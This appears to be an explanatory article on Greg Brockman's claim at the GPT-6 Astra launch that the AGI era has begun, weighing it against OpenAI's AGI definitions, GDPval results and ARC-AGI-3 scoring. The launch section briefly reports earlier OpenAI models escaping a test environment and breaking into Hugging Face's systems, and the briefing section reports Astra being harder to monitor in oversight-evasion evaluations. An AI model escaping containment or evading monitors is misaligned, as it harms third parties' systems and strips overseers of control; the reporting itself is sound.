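# Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" claim and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra

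## The launch of GPT-6 Astra and what Brockman said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an artificial intelligence model, on Thursday 3 September 2026. The same day, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, though researchers have no agreed definition. OpenAI's announcement also featured a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize foundation builds and runs the test.

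Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe until 2015, when he left and co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others. He held the same post at OpenAI before becoming its president, and he was the public face of the Astra launch, according to the introduction to *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in Stratechery, a technology business newsletter.

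OpenAI stressed Astra's "computer use" feature most. Astra operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does, so it does not need a purpose-built link to every program. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra's training run was the company's largest yet. Forlini reported in Fortune (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026) that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, at the Stargate site in Texas. Fried reported in Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) that earlier OpenAI models had a significant role in supervising the training, for the first time at the company.

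At launch, OpenAI gave the model only to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cybersecurity access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. One reason for the limited release was the risk of hacking. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety policy, which means that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a human guiding each step. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI held Astra back while adding safeguards. Another reason was capacity, as a spokesperson told Forlini that Astra is "a very large model".

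The briefing came first on 3 September. Fried's report and Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), written for the trade site VentureBeat, were both published at 11 a.m. Californian time, and Franzen places the briefing earlier that day. OpenAI published its launch post and began the rollout the same day. Greg Kamradt reported a score of 62.7% in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also dated 3 September. This was lower than OpenAI's score because the software around the model was different.

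### The briefing

OpenAI held the briefing behind closed doors, and Brockman's remarks are available only as quotations across several news reports. Fried, Forlini and Franzen reported on it directly, as did Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, a site for software developers. Siegler quotes Lardinois's account at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Other outlets quote a few more lines from Wired and the Washington Post. Wording that appears in several of these accounts is about as reliable as a quotation from a closed event can be.

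AGI was only part of the session. Clark talked about the training run. Mia Glaese, another vice president of research, described how people would give the model longer and more complex jobs. OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor in evaluations of whether a model can evade oversight, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring. Brockman spent much of his time on computer use. When reporters pressed him on how the US government had reviewed the model before release, he declined to discuss it.

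Fried reported that he called Astra a "generational leap". The phrase compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier models, not with humans. Clark gave it some support, saying that the step from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, to Astra was larger than the step from earlier models to Sol on the measurements OpenAI tracks during the first stage of training. That doesn't establish whether Astra is AGI, since a leap of that kind could happen well below AGI or above it.

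Brockman began by conceding that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Lardinois. Forlini reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thinks it has come in bits and pieces. Before the launch, he had told Stratechery that OpenAI's people at first imagined a point in time that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all." If AGI arrives gradually, no single model can mark its arrival, and any date that people later settle on will be partly a convention.

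Forlini, Lardinois and Wired all quote Brockman, in almost identical words, as saying "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He then suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI was created "about this time", according to Gizmodo, which cites Wired. Fried quotes a similar remark, "I think it might be about this model". Forlini reports that Brockman went a little further and said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

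A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual function, referring to the company's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and that it had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports the same exchange for Android Authority and notes that Brockman did not make the declaration on OpenAI's behalf. He did give his own opinion, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

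Fewer sources carry that last quotation than the others. Fried and Forlini do not print it, and neither does Lardinois in the part that Siegler reproduces. But Fried paraphrases it, writing that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Washington Post also had a version of both halves of the quotation, which Constantin repeated in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) for The Next Web. In it, Brockman says he will "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether "this" qualifies, and adds, "I think we're there." The accounts agree closely enough that the substance is not in doubt.

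Fried, Franzen and Lardinois all report that Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the very end. He didn't qualify the remark, though he had qualified nearly everything else he said about AGI.

### A belief, an era and a declaration

Coverage of the launch conflated three claims that Brockman had mostly kept separate: that he personally believes AGI is here, that a new era has begun, and that OpenAI has declared its model to be AGI. The headline of Fried's report attributes the closing line to OpenAI. The subheading of Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* goes further, attributing to the company the claim that Astra "marks the arrival of AGI". Franzen's opening sentence also attributes its claim to the company, but qualifies it with "likely". Horne distinguished the claims most carefully, writing that OpenAI was not officially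 calling Astra AGI but that one of its founders thought AGI had arrived.

Brockman's strongest claim was his personal belief that "we're there," meaning that AI has already passed his own threshold for AGI. The Washington Post took him to mean that Astra qualifies as AGI. This seems a fair reading, since he left others to decide whether the model qualified "for them" and then gave his own answer. Readers cannot check that answer, because in the quotations from the briefing he names no ability that a system must have, and no test that it must pass, before he would call it AGI.

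This is a little odd, because in the Stratechery interview Brockman praised Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence for the way Turing replaced a word nobody could define with an operational test. Under that test, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell it from a human in conversation. Brockman has not proposed a comparable test for AGI, and he agreed when the interviewer remarked that the meaning of AGI was still just as unsettled.

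The claim about an era does not require Astra to be AGI. Brockman told Stratechery that "in some ways" the AGI era had already begun, and in the same answer that the model to "cross most people's AGI threshold" might turn out to be the previous one, Astra or the next. On that account, the era would have begun even if only the next model crossed that threshold. At the briefing, he called the feeling "not unreasonable", which is weaker than calling it correct. His suggestion that people will later date AGI to "about this time" is a forecast of what historians and the public will say, so nobody could confirm or refute it in September 2026.

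In the Stratechery interview, the phrase "AGI era" had a slightly different meaning. The interviewer had suggested to Brockman that AI systems which need ever fewer rules must eventually become uncontrollable. He replied that this was "the core of the moment", and that safety, security and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. In that answer, "AGI era" means a period in which making models safe is harder than making them capable. Hardly anybody at the briefing would have understood it that way, because there the same words came at the end of a product launch.

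OpenAI did not formally declare that Astra is AGI, and Brockman did not say yes when asked directly about such a declaration. The opening paragraphs of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describe "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and list the fields in which it leads, but do not state that it is AGI. The notice on the company's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, opens in the same terms. It also promises that Astra can do anything a person can do on a computer, which is a very large promise but is limited to computer tasks.

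Still, reporters had some excuse for attributing the claim to the company. Brockman is OpenAI's president and a co-founder, he was speaking at an official launch event, and he did not qualify "Welcome to the AGI era" with "for me personally". OpenAI got the headline without having to make the declaration itself, whether or not anyone planned it that way. His "mission concept" answer adds to the ambiguity, because people inside OpenAI also use "AGI" to mean the thing the company makes. He told Stratechery that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for both personal life and work, which comes close to using AGI as the name of a product line.

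### What Brockman rested the claim on

Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score came out on the same day as Brockman's claim, and the test has AGI in its name, so readers might assume that the score was the reason for the claim. OpenAI emphasized the result, writing in the first paragraph of its launch post that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A test is saturated when the best score is so near the maximum that the test can no longer separate better systems. OpenAI also printed an endorsement from Kamradt of ARC Prize, who wrote that Astra had beaten the foundation's baseline for human efficiency in 96% of the levels and had in effect reached human performance on this benchmark.

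*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary from the Italian site noze, reports that Brockman also called ARC-AGI-3 saturated. Calling a test saturated means that it is time for a harder one. To conclude from saturation that AGI has arrived, one must also assume that a system which masters ARC-AGI-3 has the breadth of ability that AGI implies.

None of these reporters recorded Brockman stating that premise. The quotations in Fried's and Forlini's reports do not connect the score to AGI, and neither do those that Siegler took from Lardinois. Lardinois introduces the AGI remarks by writing that Brockman "took things a bit further than the benchmarks". In the Stratechery interview, Brockman does not bring up ARC-AGI-3 when discussing what AGI is and when it arrives. He does mention that Astra is saturating a number of tests, but he is talking about cybersecurity.

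Journalists made the link between Brockman's claim and the ARC-AGI-3 score. Franzen asked in a subheading whether a score of that size on ARC-AGI-3 amounts to AGI, then explained why the comparison with other models was not straightforward. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) puts Brockman's "we're there" next to the score and treats the benchmark numbers as support for some of his confidence. The score was not quite settled on launch day. Franzen, who had OpenAI's launch materials in advance, gave it as 98.6%, so 99.9% may have been a late figure.

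Brockman gave computer use as a reason for his claim. Forlini reports that, to Brockman, it could count as the start of the AGI era. He told reporters it was "a particularly important part of what's new" and described a model that gets through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed.

Franzen's report and the Stratechery interview together give the clearest account of the reasoning behind this. Brockman argued that for the past two years AI systems have depended on connectors, pieces of software that people write by hand to join a model to one program. Each connector exposes only some of what the program can do, and many programs have nothing for a connector to attach to. But all of this software already has an interface that a general-purpose intelligence can use, because its makers built it for people. A model that can read the pixels on a screen and operate a keyboard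 and mouse can therefore use any program that a person can. Brockman told Stratechery that such a model is "almost this universal connector".

Brockman dates this idea to November 2015, before OpenAI had properly started, when its founders imagined training a single AI end to end on screen, keyboard and mouse to do any task people wanted help with. He told the briefing that with Astra, OpenAI had built "the first agent that feels like it's actually able to do that". So the generality that impressed him was the range of jobs the model can do once it can operate ordinary software. After waiting eleven years for this, he may well have felt that an era had begun when it worked.

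This argument for AGI has gaps. A model may be able to open every program and still do poor work in many of them. In its launch materials, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra was nearly twice as fast and about seven points better, but it still missed more than a quarter of the possible score. That is real progress, though it is hard to see why it would make Astra AGI if Sol was not. The result also covers only work that people do at a screen.

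OpenAI also offered demonstrations as evidence at the launch. It showed a video in which employees talked to Astra and the model turned a yellow circle into a rocket and then into a three-dimensional game. Fried describes it formatting a legal contract while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Forlini called the interaction seamless, "albeit staged", and Fried thought it remained to be seen how well the model would manage such tasks in the real world without critical errors. Brockman acknowledged to Stratechery that not all the problems were solved, and said companies would need guardrails, oversight and tracking of what these systems do.

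In the same interview, Brockman came closer to giving a criterion for AGI. The interviewer proposed that AGI has to do with learning, and asked whether a model that only writes notes to itself could count, or whether it must keep learning continuously in its own parameters. Brockman called this a detail. He said the real question is whether the system behaves as one would expect of "a real AI", learning from its user and adapting to what the user needs, however engineers achieve that. He was struck by how far models had come with a plain scratchpad and short contexts (a context is the text a model can take in at once), when two years earlier people had thought very long contexts essential.

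He said that OpenAI's staff had spent the year painstakingly writing sets of instructions, which they call skills, to show models the right way to do things inside the company. Several of these now made Astra's results worse, because the model found better approaches. He did not present this as a case for AGI, but if it holds up outside OpenAI, it is arguably more interesting evidence of general ability than a video of a tennis booking, because it concerns how the model performs without instructions on how to do a task. However, it is an anecdote from the president of the company that sells the model, and he gave no numbers.

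### Before and after 3 September

Brockman had been moving towards the claim for some months. In April 2026, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said he considered the long debate over how far AI models built on text could go settled, saying "it is going to go to AGI." He still placed AGI in the future then, and expected much better models within the year.

Stratechery published its interview with Brockman on 4 September, the day after the briefing, but recorded it before the announcement. His talk in the interview of the previous model, this one or the next is vaguer than "we're there", so his position became firmer between the recording and the briefing. The interview is therefore not evidence that he narrowed, withdrew or repeated the claim after the briefing.

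OpenAI continued to describe Astra in the same terms. *GPT‑6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, published for business customers a week after the launch, opens with the same "most intelligent and aligned model" and the same list of fields, then describes how little a company has to rebuild to use it. By then Astra was available in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and to developers, so many of the people to whom Brockman had left the verdict could try it.

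## How the claim compares with OpenAI's own definitions of AGI

OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI. The better known one, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is in the company's charter, which states the principles behind its mission. The other, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", appears in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on how the company would prepare for AGI, and in the mission statement in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

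Brockman named no criterion at the briefing, but *The OpenAI Mission*, a blog post he wrote with fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever in OpenAI's early years, defined AGI as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is nearly the charter's wording, although "automated" is a weaker requirement than "highly autonomous". So it seems fair to judge Brockman's claim by the charter's definition. Franzen also used that definition, quoting it in the first sentence of his launch report to explain what AGI meant.

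The "generally smarter" definition is much harder to check because it mentions neither work nor autonomy. The same essay describes the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". That fits Brockman's view that AGI arrived in bits and pieces, but the definition lacks the threshold it needs to separate AGI from less intelligent systems.

### The charter's four conditions

To count as AGI under the charter, a system must be highly autonomous and do better than humans, the work it does better must have economic value, and it must cover most work of that kind. OpenAI's launch materials had a fair amount of evidence on autonomy but very little on the rest of the definition.

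Evidence of autonomy would include records of long and varied jobs that the system finished without a person stepping in, and of how often someone had to correct it. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows across 55 fields, against 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, against 18.1% for Sol. These are real gains, and the second is very large, but Astra still scored well below 100% on both tests. It is hard to call a system highly autonomous if somebody has to check which jobs it got wrong.

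AutomationBench results also depend a lot on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, gave Astra 69% and Sol 60% on its own version. Astra leads on both versions, but it succeeds most of the time only on this one.

OpenAI also limits how far Astra acts alone. According to the launch post, the model fills in routine gaps itself but waits for the user on consequential decisions, and safety checks can pause or stop a task. The charter doesn't specify whether "highly autonomous" refers to what a system could do or to what its maker allows it to do. If it refers to what a system could do, these limits don't count against Astra.

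The launch tables can't show whether Astra outperforms humans, because every column is for an AI model. Elsewhere, the post does compare Astra with people, citing ARC Prize's finding about human efficiency in its games and a result in mathematics. Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, after it had stood at 246 for more than a decade. Astra clearly helped to go beyond the best human result in work that universities pay people to do, though that work is a tiny part of the economy.

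Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work may depend on whether one counts occupations, tasks, hours or wages. The launch materials offer no evidence about physical work, since Astra's abilities at launch were those of a computer user. Nurses, builders and cooks do a great deal of economically valuable work away from a screen, and the charter doesn't exclude it, though people at AI companies often talk as if it did.

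The charter also doesn't specify which humans an AI must outperform. Drafting a contract better than the average person is much easier than drafting one better than a lawyer, and presumably an employer would only be interested in an AI that could do the latter.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, a test introduced in September 2025 to measure models on paid knowledge work, addresses several of these problems. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of their tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

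The list of occupations in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes software developers, lawyers and financial managers, but also concierges, pharmacists, private detectives and police supervisors.

People who do these jobs wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them as a "gold" subset. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished work. One task for audio technicians is to make a one-page stage plan for a five-member touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor and numbering the inputs and outputs. A task takes a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

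To grade a model, OpenAI gives it the same request and files that the human professional received. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the two pieces of work, which are unlabelled. The model wins if the grader prefers its work and ties if the grader judges the two equally good. In the first study, each model attempted every gold task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for nine comparisons per task. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied.

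This is far closer to the charter than a set of games is, because the work is real, people are paid for it, and the opponent is an experienced professional. It still has several weaknesses as a test for AGI:

- Ties count. A model that tied every comparison would score 100% without outperforming anybody. To check the charter's condition one would need the wins alone.
- Graders often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues found that human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The blinding was also imperfect, since OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes and Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.
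- The tasks are one-shot. The model gets all the context at the start and hands in one piece of work, with no client to question and no second draft. When the researchers gave models less context, their results got worse.
- The test leaves out manual work, and also work that depends on talking to other people, on a company's private software or on knowledge that nobody has written down. A registered nurse in GDPval writes a care plan and never sees a patient.

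A high GDPval score would support the claim that a model can match professionals at self-contained computer tasks that someone else has defined. It would provide little evidence of autonomy, because deciding what needs doing is a large part of many jobs and GDPval doesn't test it.

### The missing result for Astra

OpenAI's launch post for Astra doesn't include a GDPval result. The news site EconoTimes pointed this out on 28 October 2026, almost eight weeks after the launch, and concluded that the released results didn't settle whether Astra met the charter's standard.

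The last GDPval win-or-tie figures came in April 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven months earlier, the best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, had scored 47.6%. Brockman was still describing AGI as something to come in April 2026, which suggests that he did not treat GDPval as his threshold for it.

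By July the company had switched to a different measure, GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis built from OpenAI's tasks. It was the only GDPval result in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published for the launch of Sol. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a chess system in which beating strong opponents raises a player's rating. Sol had 1,747.8 points, just behind Claude Fable 5 on 1,759.6 and far ahead of GPT-5.5 on 1,493.7. In September OpenAI dropped that row from its tables too.

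Six days after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, reported that Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on GDPval-AA. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. The gap is small, but one would expect a model that OpenAI's president had just linked to the arrival of AGI to score higher than Sol.

Astra may have done worse because it stopped too early. Artificial Analysis also counted the turns each model took, meaning rounds of acting and looking at the result, and Astra took 24 per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for two Claude models. This explanation is plausible because Patwardhan and colleagues had found that telling GPT-5 to check its work rigorously raised its win rate by five percentage points. Presentation may also have mattered. On a separate test of projects lasting several weeks, Astra beat Sol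 by about 90 points overall and did better on analysis, but its documents looked worse. If either explanation is right, the drop has more to do with the model's habits than with its intelligence, though an employer would still receive a worse document.

OpenAI may have left out the GDPval-AA result because it was bad, but public information can't confirm this. Astra beats Sol in every row of the launch tables that has a figure for both models, and a GDPval-AA row would have been the exception. OpenAI may also have known the score, because its tables included Artificial Analysis's overall index, which had GDPval-AA as a component in April. But OpenAI did publish several results in which Astra lost to Claude models, including that index.

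GDPval-AA cannot replace the missing figure because it compares models with each other. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, sets its scale by fixing one DeepSeek model at 1600 and does not include human professionals. In late November 2026, nine of the fifteen highest entries were from Anthropic and none were from OpenAI.

Astra has no score on the original test, but that is not evidence that it is bad at professional work. The ratings allow a rough guess at how it would have done. If Astra was 45 points below Sol, it was still about 200 points above GPT-5.5, which won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals on the original test. Astra would probably have matched or beaten professionals in most comparisons too. This guess cannot replace running the test, because the two versions use different set-ups and ratings shift as new models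 join.

### Objections to the definitions themselves

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, thinks both definitions are flawed. If she is right, it is pointless to ask whether Astra meets them. In the week after the launch, she told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, why she objects to the definitions.

She objected that the charter's phrase "economically valuable" involves a value judgement. What counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and the phrase puts productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. She asked why economic value should set the threshold for *general* intelligence.

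One objection to the charter's definition is that its threshold moves. If a government doubled the pay of care workers, the same AI system would cover a smaller share of economically valuable work without having changed. That seems right, and it is a real problem for anyone who wants "AGI" to describe a property of the system itself. A second objection is that the charter measures the wrong thing. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the charter is about who benefits from AI and who might be harmed by it, and that the share of paid work a system can take over matters a great deal for that purpose. The definition works better as a warning about economic effects than as a theory of intelligence.

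In *GDPx*, a newer benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that building a test from shares of GDP or lists of occupations is a mistake, because the first large revenues from AI will come from a few fields with high returns. Their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. GDPval includes the first two of these. The best model on GDPx scores 12%, while GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval. The scores measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, but someone arguing that AGI has or hasn't arrived could pick whichever of these two respectable tests of valuable work supported their view.

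Johnson objects that nobody can measure "generally smarter than humans" without first specifying which humans it refers to, what the system must be smarter at, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. Astra is clearly better than nearly everyone at some mathematics, but it still fails a good share of the office jobs that OpenAI tested. Whether that makes it "generally smarter" depends on how much weight each result gets, which the definition doesn't specify.

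These objections don't make Brockman's claim false, but his "we're there" can't be a finding that Astra passed OpenAI's own standard, because OpenAI has never turned either definition into a pass-or-fail test. GDPval was the closest attempt, and Astra had no score on it.

### Altman's view

Only days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath on the Sources podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. Asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI in the charter's sense, he said it "sort of" had, or was "close, at least". He thought many people would look at current models and say AGI had arrived. He also expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

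Altman's claim is weaker than Brockman's. Astra was nearly ready for release when Altman spoke, so if he was still waiting for a system he would call AGI, he presumably did not think Astra qualified. The two differ on timing by months at most, but they are the most senior people at the company.

Altman also said that declaring AGI would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. This dismissal is convenient for OpenAI, because a company that treats AGI as meaningless never has to show that it has built it. It is also awkward, because the charter still defines OpenAI's mission in terms of AGI, and days later Brockman closed a product launch with the term Altman had dismissed as irrelevant marketing.

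### The Microsoft clause

For several years, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, but it covered only technology from before AGI, according to OpenAI's page on its corporate structure. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and the page gave the charter's definition as the standard. By declaring AGI, the board could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable systems, and OpenAI stood to gain from that decision.

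The companies changed this in October 2025, announcing in a joint statement that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI, with safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

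In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the trigger. Under the revised agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, subject to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Brockman was referring to this change when he told reporters that the term "AGI" no longer had a contractual function.

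The charter still attaches a consequence to AGI. In it, OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman believes, this promise can no longer apply, because no other project can get there first. No reporter seems to have asked Brockman about this.

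### Motive

Brockman was not trying to get OpenAI out of its obligations to Microsoft. Given the history of the clause, his words could not have had that effect by September 2026. A year earlier, the same remark from OpenAI's president might have started a dispute between the two companies.

The change also made the claim less risky to make. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would have had to submit a declaration of AGI to outside experts, who would have needed some standard to judge it by. Now no panel has to check the claim, and OpenAI's president risks little beyond some mockery if he is wrong, which is a reason to give the claim less weight.

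Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, suggested a different motive. He told Information Age that he agreed with Altman's description of AGI as an irrelevant marketing term, but that the term had more meaning for OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to go public.

Walsh is right that OpenAI has an interest in the claim, and the link between AGI and fundraising is old. Brockman and Sutskever defined AGI in the same post that announced a new legal structure for OpenAI, which they said would let it raise more capital. But "need" is probably too strong. Investors put very large sums into OpenAI while Brockman still placed AGI in the future, and many presumably care more about revenue than the label.

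Brockman may well believe what he said, and having an incentive to say it isn't evidence that he is insincere. The incentive is a reason to look for support that doesn't come from OpenAI. It can't explain everything he said, because a company that only wanted publicity could have made the formal declaration when a reporter offered the chance, and Brockman declined. He may have declined partly because companies about to sell shares have to be careful with formal statements they can't back up.

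## How ARC-AGI-3 tests and scores an agent

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, ran the tests behind Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, so OpenAI did not report them on its own. AI companies are among its donors, but ARC Prize promises in its testing policy that donors get no special access to the hidden games and no say over what it publishes.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI also differs from OpenAI's. The foundation's technical report on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. The definition does not include economic value. The test measures how efficiently an agent learns something it has never seen, using 135 games that ARC Prize's own designers made for it.

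### One game from the agent's side

ARC Prize publishes only a four-character code for each game, such as ls20 for one of the public games, because a name might reveal what the game is about.

At each turn the agent receives the screen as a grid of numbers. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, the grid has at most 64 by 64 cells, and each cell holds a number from 0 to 15 that stands for a colour. The agent also gets a list of the actions it may take, which in ls20 are up, down, left and right. Other games let it click on a cell, undo a move, or press a key whose effect depends on the game, such as rotating an object. The game waits for the agent between turns, so reacting quickly doesn't help.

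ARC Prize's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains only how to reply, so the agent has to find out what counts as winning.

In the game ls20, the player moves around a map, changes a symbol until it matches another object, and brings it to that object, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the levels build on each other in a preview version of the game, which had eight levels. On level 1, the agent must use an object to change the shape of a key so that it opens the exit door. A bar on the screen shows how many steps remain before the level restarts. Level 2 adds pellets that refill the bar, and on level 3 the key's colour matters too. On the last level, the agent sees only part of the map. The current version has seven levels.

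The agent gets no points or hints while playing. Its only feedback is the changing picture and the move to the next level. It may restart a level at any time, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a restart counts as an action and that the agent can never return to a completed level.

ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities, and ls20 requires all of them. Exploration means trying the controls to see what they do. Modelling means turning those observations into rules that predict what happens next, for example that a certain object changes the key. Goal-setting means working out that the key should match the door, without being told there is a key or a door. Planning and execution means choosing a route that reaches everything before the steps run out, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

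The designers also tried to keep out anything a model could have learned from reading. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose.

ARC Prize's standard was that random key presses should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries. It exempts the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

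### The RHAE formula

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for an hour before each key press, or run its own calculations, without losing points. ARC Prize reports the cost of a run separately.

The technical report gives the score for a completed level as:

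level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the agent took. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

As printed, the equation would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 132%. That seems to be a slip, because the text around it gives the maximum as 115%. The official scoring program squares the ratio first and applies the cap afterwards, as *OPINE-World* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026) both record:

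level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

To find h, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level on their first time through the game from fewest actions to most, and uses the middle person's count. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-place count. It does this separately for each level, so the baselines for one game can come from several different people. People who got stuck on a level have no effect on its baseline.

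Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions and the agent takes 40. The ratio is 0.5, which is squared to give a score of 25% for the level. Without the squaring, the agent would score 50%, which ARC Prize thought too generous for such a wasteful solution. An agent that took 200 actions would score 1%. One that took 18 would reach the 115% cap, and taking even fewer actions would not raise its score.

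The level scores then go into a weighted average, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completed the first k:

game score = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

S₁ to Sₙ are the level scores. The fraction before the comma is a ceiling. It stops an agent from making up for levels it never solved by being very fast on the easy ones. The total score is the plain average of all the game scores:

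total score = sum of the game scores / number of games

The table shows an invented game with six levels, the fewest that ARC Prize allows. The agent solves the first five and fails the last.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.15 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
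| 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 40 | not solved | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21 and the last column to 12.30, so the game score is 12.30 / 21, or 58.6%. This is below the 71.4% ceiling (15 / 21) for solving five of six levels, so the ceiling doesn't change the score. The agent solved 83% of the levels and matched or beat the human baseline on four of them, but the unsolved level accounted for more than a quarter of the total weight.

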